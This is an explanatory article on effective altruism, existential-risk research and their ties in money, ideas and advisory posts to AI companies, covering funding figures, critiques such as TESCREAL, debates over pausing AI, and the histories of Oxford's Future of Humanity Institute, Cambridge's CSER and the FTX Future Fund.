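# Effective altruism, existential-risk research and the technology industry: shared ideas, money and advisory posts

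## The communities, the companies and the kinds of influence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began between about 2009 and 2012, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them pay for malaria nets and vaccines. Others work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of their money now goes to the risk from artificial intelligence. People who worry about this risk, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists, share ideas, donors and staff with the technology industry, especially the companies that build the most capable AI models. These ties have brought research money, board seats, government posts and, recently, much political conflict. It is harder to establish how far they have changed what companies and governments do.

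### From charity evaluation to AI

The moral argument for effective altruism is older than the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a child dying on another continent has the same claim on our help as a neighbour's child ten yards away. If that is right, the practical question is which charity does the most good with a given sum. In 2007 Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund, set up GiveWell in the United States to answer it.

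The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate a tenth of their income, in 2009. Two years later MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The founders still had no name for the people they were recruiting. In an email of October 2011, quoted in Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill complained that the current term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks". After a round of brainstorming, the umbrella charity over the two groups became the Centre for Effective Altruism. Critics give a similar account of the origin. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (Crary, 2021), for example, describes a programme that two Oxford philosophers formulated to rationalise charitable giving.

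Effective altruism began as a charity project, and its method partly explains why it turned towards the risk of human extinction. Effective altruists commonly compare problems by how much good solving them would do, how much progress extra resources would bring, and how little others already spend on them. The last test favours causes that most donors find strange.

Existential risk was one such cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, gave the term its usual definition in a 2002 essay. The definition covers events that would permanently end humanity's prospects, including a collapse from which the survivors could never recover. It excludes most of what people ordinarily call catastrophes, such as a genocide or a deep recession, unless they have that effect.

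Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, gives a reason to put existential risks first. About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity lasts another million years at that rate, 130 trillion people are still to come. By this rough arithmetic, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 130 million lives in expectation, more than any health charity could. The argument holds only if lives that may never begin count as much as those of people alive now, and if somebody can tell which actions shift such a small probability. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) called longtermism a growing strain of EA, popular among "an elite slice of people in tech and politics".

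A person can fear AI without holding any of these ideas, since anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years is afraid for people already living. A separate community with that fear formed around the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and the web forum LessWrong. From the late 2000s its members began to mix with the Oxford groups and with GiveWell's followers. According to its accounts (2025), Effective Ventures UK, long the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, later shared an Oxford building, Trajan House, with two affiliates that had a similar mission, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Both institutes have since closed.

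Large grants came later, after Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, began to fund AI safety in 2015. AI safety here means research and policy work to prevent harm from AI, mostly catastrophe and loss of control. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field was tiny and the grants felt highly speculative. One of them, $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around a hundred each. Berger spent most of those years on global health, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. He changed his mind because AI progress did not slow, though each year he half expected it to.

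### Donors and companies

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, more than $200 million of it from other donors.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has distributed $141 million since 2019, according to the online Longterm Wiki. The fund's 2025 round came to $34 million, and 86 per cent of it went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a tally based on a brief look at the websites of 89 recipients. Sam Bankman-Fried, another large donor, stopped giving in 2022 when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

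Three companies matter most. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Former OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, began in 2010 as an independent London company, and Google bought it in 2014.

### Does global health still receive more money than AI?

In November 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged in an interview with the news agency AFP that AI safety was getting the most emphasis in the movement. But he said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, since for many years global health and development had received "much more money than AI" (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

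*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives the broadest tally, covering more than seventy organisations that raise or direct money on EA principles. The dollar sums for 2025 below apply Moore's rounded percentages to the rounded totals. For 2026 there are only commitments and forecasts. Coefficient Giving announced its health money in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) and its AI money in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

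| Giving | Global health | Catastrophic risk, mostly AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 2025 | about $1 billion (50%) | about $600 million (30%) | Moore |
| Coefficient Giving alone, 2025 | about $350 million (35%) | about $500 million (50%) | Moore |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $1 billion, to GiveWell's recommendations only | over $1 billion, AI only | Coefficient Giving in July, Coefficient Giving in September |

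Robinson's claim was right for the network as a whole in 2025. The $600 million includes work on pandemics, so global health received somewhere near twice what AI did. The claim no longer held for the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. That was double the previous year's figure and about what it gave to global health.

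Funding for health and for AI looks roughly level in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts grants that approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving also funds other health work. But Coefficient Giving calls its billion for GiveWell "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", while it plans to keep increasing its AI funding as long as it finds projects worth backing. If both statements hold, Robinson's sentence will be out of date fairly soon.

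All these numbers are approximate. Moore works for Giving What We Can, the sheet behind the totals is not public, and the division by cause was a rough exercise done with help from Anthropic's Claude. Some funders, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, supplied no figure for 2025, so the AI share is too low. Moore credits GiveWell with about $490 million for 2025, while GiveWell reports $418 million of grants, so the two are presumably counting different things.

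Public grant databases are no more reliable. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) first concluded from them that EA grant-making had fallen steadily since 2022, but withdrew this conclusion after readers supplied missing data. One reader raised the deeper problem that being "an EA funder" is a matter of degree. Many foundations with no link to the movement fund the same evidence-backed health programmes, some of which are older than EA. Including their money puts global health far ahead of other causes, while excluding it makes the total depend on which funders accept the label.

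### Who effective altruists are

Most information about effective altruism's members comes from a survey that the research group Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The latest full round, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Roughly 1,850 of them answered the part on causes, which Ballan summarises in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

The respondents were young, with a median age of 31, up from 25 in 2014. Men made up 69 per cent and women 26 per cent, three quarters of respondents described themselves as white, and a quarter were vegan. Of those who named a university, nearly 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25, most commonly Oxford.

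Seventy per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left, 12 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right. Another 7 per cent chose libertarian, a smaller share than in the survey's early years. The left group, excluding the centre left, had shrunk since 2022. Among respondents the survey team could follow from one round to the next, a change of mind is a more likely explanation than some readers' assumption that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. About 27 per cent of those on the left in 2022 called themselves centre left two years later, and leftists were no more likely than centrists to disappear from the sample.

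The survey's main weakness is its sample. No one has a list of effective altruists to sample from, and Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* cites high non-response as one obstacle to describing the whole population. People with looser ties to the movement probably answer less often. About 40 per cent fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022, and the 2024 survey predates the political fights of 2025 and 2026. The typical respondent is an employee in their early thirties, so the percentages are a poor guide to the few donors, trustees and officials who are central to arguments about influence.

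### Belief, money, posts and decisions

Discussions of the movement's influence tend to conflate four things: holding similar beliefs, receiving money, holding a post and changing a decision. Proof of one does not establish the others, so each needs its own evidence. All four come up in the seven cases that follow, which range from university research centres to election spending.

The best evidence of what people believe is what they say and write. According to Moore, Dario Amodei took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student, and according to eNCA, he now distances himself from the movement. Both accounts can be true, because a student pledge to give to charity does not establish what he thinks about the long-run future as a chief executive. Nor does his sister's marriage to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. People's descriptions of their own beliefs are not fully reliable either,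 since after FTX and the attacks from Washington they have reason to play down a connection. Critics have coined names for these beliefs, including "techno-utopian approach" and "TESCREAL", but the names do not show who holds them.

Grant records and charity accounts show fairly well who gave money and what the donor wanted done with it, but they don't show whether the grantee adopted the donor's views. Coefficient Giving was the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing, and nobody supposes that its grants turned Californian housing activists into longtermists. When a grantee does share the donor's views, it matters whether the views came before the grant, because a donor who funds people who already agree hasn't persuaded them. The money may still have an effect, by letting those people work full time or drawing others into the field.

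A post is a position from which someone advises or decides, such as a board seat, a trusteeship, a funded fellowship, a place on an advisory body or a civil service job. Appointments are usually public, but what led to them often is not. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, and Coefficient Giving says they are a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. The programme is a real route from donors' money to jobs close to power, but it admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and some of those it picks would have found such jobs anyway.

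Influence over decisions is the hardest of the four kinds to show, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A law may contain exactly what a funded group asked for but have passed because of trade unions, worried parents or a governor's ambitions. An official may hold a relevant post for years and lose every argument, and an outsider with no grant or post may change a minister's mind with an essay. Useful evidence would be successive drafts of a bill, a vote that one member swung, or testimony from people who were present when the decision was made.

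The companies can also influence the movement. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire think making grants is about as useful as doing safety work at a large AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. Someone who takes the company job may give the movement influence inside the company, or may become an employee with a large stake in the company's success.

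## What the shared worldview is said to be

Grant-makers and people at AI companies commonly believe that AI will transform the world and that skilled technologists should steer it. These beliefs are the core of their shared worldview, so a grant-maker who joins an AI company may not have to change many opinions. Between 2021 and 2024, three groups of scholars tried to describe this worldview more precisely through its moral assumptions, its origins and the habits of the people who hold it.

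### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised existential-risk research in *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They have since described pressure over funding. A revised version of *Democratising Risk* appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

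In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential-risk research. They consider it the field's founding and still dominant approach, and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human, with far longer lives, greater intelligence and more pleasure, perhaps as digital minds. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the largest total well-being, whoever enjoys it, so an extra happy person counts as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that in at least some choices, the expected effect on the far future should decide what we do.

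Posthumans might be much happier than we are, and there might be a great many of them. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's estimate of some 10³⁸ simulated minds per century in our part of the universe. If each of those lives is a gain, and the far future takes priority, then failing to reach that future is a catastrophe even if nobody dies. On Bostrom's definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this odd.

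They describe an ideal type, so a given author may accept only part of it. This makes the account harder to refute, but they do point to specific texts, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and essays by Karnofsky that they think strongly echo the approach. By May 2021 Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a paper that offered an alternative framework had 24.

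Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. But a survey of philosophers doesn't measure public opinion, and the membership of a transhumanist association is little guide to how many outsiders would accept a much longer life. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows what the wider population thinks of transhumanism. They also cite surveys in which support for adding future people varied with the context. Few people probably hold all three assumptions at once, but it is much less clear that each assumption is rare on its own.

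They accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but they worry about who gets to decide. They borrow a definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and would be unlikely to result from a random draw. Existential-risk researchers cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich technologists fund much of their work and sometimes advise the centres they fund.

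According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's main texts treat technological progress as something people cannot or should not stop, and so recommend "differential technological development", which means building protective technologies before dangerous ones. Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet *The Precipice* supports research into aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than a delay or a moratorium. AGI is a hypothetical system with human-level ability or better across most tasks, and "aligned" means that its goals match the ones people intend. The field's advice is very convenient for AI companies. The 2024 chapter states in its opening summary that the approach fits the interests of elites "who are also contributing to existential risk". The 2021 abstract did not make this claim, though both versions call the field elitist.

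A fit between ideas and interests doesn't show that the interests produced the ideas. If people in the field often gave advice that the companies disliked, that would count against the argument, and some now give such advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community around LessWrong, wants AI research paused indefinitely, as Ozy Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field rarely considered bans, although states did give up hostile weather modification under a 1976 convention. Their complaint fits the books they examined better than the present range of opinion.

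### TESCREAL and the claim about eugenics

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent about ten years in the longtermist movement, instead start by asking why anyone wants to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they read the writings of leading figures, used investigative reporting on money and projects, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

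TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, around 1990. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Cosmists want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning and decisions. Torres recalled in Truthdig's public discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience, because the same people kept turning up under several headings. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism.

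The genealogy begins with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Galton's followers hoped to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Torres says some of these eugenicists then asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human, and so developed transhumanism. Later, genetic engineering offered a way to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres describe the movement that followed as the second wave of eugenics and treat the TESCREAL ideologies as examples of it.

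These views are linked to AGI by people who held them and wanted to build such a system. Gebru considers the decisive case to be Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-wrote what she describes as the first book on AGI and hoped that AGI would help create posthumans. Torres extends the argument to AI companies in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), saying that Google bought DeepMind to make money, but that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded it because the movement had convinced them that superintelligence would be the turning point of history.

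Gebru and Torres also claim that the attitudes were passed down along with the ideas. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists racism, ableism and sexism among the attitudes that "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Their evidence includes statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence critics call scientific racism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses their argument to contend that the promised utopia has no real place for Black people.

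The paper contains claims about descent, present attitudes and causes. The first could be entirely correct without supporting the other two much, because people can inherit an idea without sharing the beliefs of those who developed it. Galton also worked out the idea of statistical correlation, and nobody assumes that people who use correlation coefficients favour selective breeding. The quotations are good evidence about the people quoted, but to find out what AI researchers in general believe about race or disability, someone would have to ask them and a comparison group, since people who don't want AGI also talk about IQ.

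Torres makes a stronger, causal claim, telling Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic today if these ideologies had never existed. Some of the founding stories support this. According to Torres, Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky drew him and many others to AGI. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also traces OpenAI's founding to the writings of AI "doomers". An AGI project whose founders had no contact with these movements would be evidence against the claim. The reasons someone founded a company also need not explain why thousands of people work there now. Torres accepts that many employees reject the ideas or have never noticed their own proximity to them.

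The fear of machines escaping control is older than the AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate humans. The companies therefore did not invent the fear as advertising, though they may have found it useful. Wiener's essay is not evidence for or against the claim that TESCREAL ideas led people to start building AGI.

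Brennan replies most directly, arguing that the acronym lumps together people who oppose one another. Gebru and Torres count both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will kill people it could have saved. Brennan grants that they share some premises, including that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. A medieval peasant would need to learn these premises to understand American politics, but would still not know which party wanted what. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

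Torres answers that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future, in a remark quoted by DAIR. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres said that the two schools differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. This may be right about the very distant future, but it is nearly useless as a guide to next year's legislation, since one school wants the research stopped and the other wants it faster. Because both positions count as confirming the theory, we cannot use it to predict much about what a TESCREAList official would do. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes the same charge, among others, and argues for treating opinions about AI as plural.

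Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system against its purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose to test it against. They would rather see well-defined systems built for particular tasks. This argument does not depend on whether the worldview descends from Galton's ideas.

### AI safety as an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, was more interested in the people than in the origins of their ideas. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly knit group at AI events, and in 2022 it suddenly had Bankman-Fried's money behind it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and existential-risk researchers have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with clear shared values and ways of producing knowledge.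 They study how its members keep it going.

The study first traces the origins of three ideas, effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then analyses four kinds of activity through which people develop and spread them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Drawing on the study's findings, the paper describes close networks, common jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger that everyone ends up thinking alike.

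People usually become involved through online community-building, which includes career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who becomes involved this way, without anyone recruiting them at a particular moment. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the web forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in the evenings reads safety papers that other members have posted.

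The second activity is forecasting when AGI will arrive or how likely a disaster is, which gives outsiders a number to repeat. Cremer and Kemp had already complained about one such estimate, Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. The press reported it widely, often wrongly as a chance of extinction, and it is unclear how anyone could check it.

Research papers give the community technical results, and prize competitions reward work on questions the organisers choose. Ahmed and colleagues call all these practices mutually reinforcing. For example, a forecast might make a problem look urgent, a prize might draw people to work on it, and their papers might then be posted on the forums, where new students read them. Much of this happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that when these researchers built a separate intellectual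 world, they left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

Events have tested part of this account. While planning the study, Ahmed asked her co-authors why it would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later. FTX then went bankrupt and the Future Fund closed, but Ahmed told Hendrix that by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. This suggests that the community didn't exist only for Bankman-Fried's money, although other large donors stayed and may have helped sustain it.

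Some of Ahmed's observations fit less well with a community united by clear values. She kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Computer science professors took Future Fund money to get a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. These people belong to the network, or at least receive its money, without believing much of what it stands for.

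The study also has no comparison group. It explicitly leaves out any in-depth examination of parallel communities, so it cannot show that AI safety is more inward-looking than other specialised fields with strong ethical commitments. Brennan points out that every social movement raises money, courts officials and advises its members on how to talk to journalists. The critics also have a community. The papers by Gebru and Torres and by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in the same special issue of First Monday. One of its editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that she had asked around for work that was having trouble getting published, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Neither the critics' ties to one another nor AI safety's dense network of forums is a reason to dismiss the work each group produces.

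Secrecy would be a better reason for concern. Ahmed says that she and her colleagues have seen forum posts advising people to omit or play down their connection to effective altruism. When she presented the research at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the community had anything like the disclosures that accompany tobacco-funded research. Ahmed answered that it had the opposite. She does not say how many such posts there were, so the practice could be common or limited to a few cautious posts. Where it occurs, readers cannot take a funder's outlook into account.

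None of this shows how much influence the community has. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), Kevin Frazier discusses a roadmap from a bipartisan group of US senators that made headlines for its emphasis on innovation but also contained a section on safeguarding against AI risks. One could cite the roadmap as evidence of the community's influence or of its limits. People also dispute whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now.

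### Accelerationists, companies and people who want a halt

The differences are clearest on practical questions. The accelerationist row below draws on Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, and the company row draws on an OpenAI statement from the same year. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes both. The last row gives Yudkowsky's position as Brennan reports it. These are public positions, and a company has commercial reasons to describe a risk as serious but manageable.

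| | How large is the risk? | Who should build advanced AI? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Small, next to the deaths AI could prevent | Private developers, with little or no regulation | As fast as possible |
| AI companies such as OpenAI | "Massive", but open to management with guardrails | Developers who take safety seriously, themselves included | Keep going, with safeguards |
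| People who want a halt | Extinction, if anyone builds AGI with present knowledge | Nobody for now | Pause indefinitely |

Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause extinction, as Torres says, and a rough calculation illustrates this. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. A year's delay would then save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. An accelerationist who puts the entire risk below that level has no reason to wait, whereas Yudkowsky, who expects extinction, has a strong reason to.

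Once the 130 trillion future people from the longtermist estimate given earlier are counted, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in two million. Longtermism therefore makes a person much more willing to wait, provided that waiting lowers the risk and those future people still come to exist. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* presents Andreessen's view, that slowing AI is a form of murder, as a longtermist obligation. This seems wrong, because the deaths he has in mind, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, are those of people alive now or soon to be born, and the argument works best for someone who ignores the far future. Other people do use longtermism to argue for speed. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) notes that longtermism can motivate criticism of AGI as an existential risk or present AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term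 future.

The calculation leaves out whether stopping would lower the risk, which is where the companies disagree with those who want a halt. If a careful company stops and a careless rival carries on, the world may end up less safe. Cremer and Kemp found a general form of this belief among existential-risk writers, some of whom think that military and economic competition will almost certainly produce any technology that confers a strategic advantage. Someone who accepts this and also fears AI can conclude that the responsible course is to build it first, a conclusion that will seem reckless to anyone who thinks governments could enforce a ban. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of two essays on AGI, criticizes talk of inevitability for presenting the decisions of particular firms and investors as a historical law that nobody chose.

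All three groups believe that AI will transform the world, but not all of them believe that skilled technologists should steer it. Yudkowsky would leave the decision to states. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky supports a hypothetical international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even nuclear powers.

Torres, who criticises Yudkowsky for this, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but for very different reasons. Yudkowsky fears that AGI would destroy humanity before it could reach the stars, and Torres told Hendrix that even the most extreme doomers want AGI as soon as people are ready for it. Torres, by contrast, thinks the posthuman future would itself be a catastrophe for most of humanity. Brennan replies that a moratorium of any length would need some threat of force behind it, and that Torres should admit this.

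## University centres and research grants paid for by technology fortunes

In 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded, the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that a small part of it paid for Nick Bostrom and a few colleagues to work for three years on big questions about the future. Their Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lasted almost nineteen years.

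### Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had little money in its first decade. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the Oxford Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of its funding up to 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20 per cent each. Together they gave a little over £4 million. Sandberg worked at FHI almost from the start and warns that his history is not impartial.

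Some of this early money was for research on a specific topic. The European Union funded a project on human enhancement. Amlin paid a group of philosophers to study whether insurers who all relied on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg found the work useful but not a natural fit, and he admits that staff sometimes did less relevant research just to pay the bills.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 and attracted donors who already shared the institute's worries. In July 2015 the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy, for a joint centre with Cambridge on machine intelligence. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 pledge was about three times what the Oxford Martin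 School, Amlin and private donors had given in eleven years. The school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the pledge the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, although only £6 million was committed at the start and much of the rest depended on hiring. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity and research on the governance of AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

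FHI never spent a large part of this money. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and said in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) mostly blame the Faculty for its closure. The institute's closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg writes of gradual suffocation. Staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Oxford has said very little. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure academic research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom says the university's stated reason was that it didn't have the capacity to manage FHI.

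Some insiders thought FHI was responsible for much of this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training programme, criticised Bostrom in his August 2021 resignation letter for neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics.

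In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he said that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Émile Torres had found the email and was about to publish it. Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have started the trouble, though it probably made it worse.

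The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and according to staff this pressure was poorly received. Open Philanthropy was the source of the largest gift in the Faculty's history, but it could not free the institute from the Faculty's rules. FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, escaped those rules by leaving the university in 2021 and continuing as an independent organisation.

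### Cambridge and the first AI safety grants

In 2012 Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. His initial outlay was close to $200,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013), his seed money paid for lectures, workshops and staff time for writing grant applications, including one to the European Research Council. It also paid for part of an FHI manager's time. Although very small for a university research centre, his private gift could therefore help two well-known professors compete for much larger public grants.

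Later donors to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk included Matt Wage, a member of 80,000 Hours who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who managed an investment fund in New York, according to the centre's *CSER funding update*. Musk was an adviser to the centre when he pledged $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial.

He gave the money through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity that Tallinn had also helped to found. Nearly 300 teams applied. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. FLI held back another $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. The projects covered software that learns human preferences from behaviour, AI systems that explain their decisions, and human control of weapons. The joint Oxford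 and Cambridge centre got the largest grant.

Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) details with unusual precision what it got in return. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel. He argued for advancing eleven proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed these ten would otherwise have failed, and four of them won grants. About eight of the 37 funded projects had ranked too low for funding before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants.

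One adviser's opinion probably decided about a tenth of the awards, but the programme would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also thought that eight grants to people in the effective altruism community paid for work they would quite likely have done anyway. Its worry about academics outside that community was that some seemed to describe their existing research as AI safety and carry on as before.

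### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The higher figure was more than a hundred times the total of the 2015 round.

The five people who ran the FTX Future Fund included William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who had handled Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI. They tried to share decisions with people outside the group. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes discretionary budgets, mostly between $250,000 and a few million dollars, for a first group of 21 part-time grant-makers. However, the fund chose these grant-makers, and all the money came from one man's companies.

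Ough describes a "delirious summer" when it seemed that every other person in FHI's building was travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's team resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. By then the fund had granted around $100 million, by the EA Forum's estimate. Some organisations had hired people, counting on promised money that never came. Those that had received their grants had to worry that FTX's creditors would want the money back. Effective Ventures later agreed to return about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

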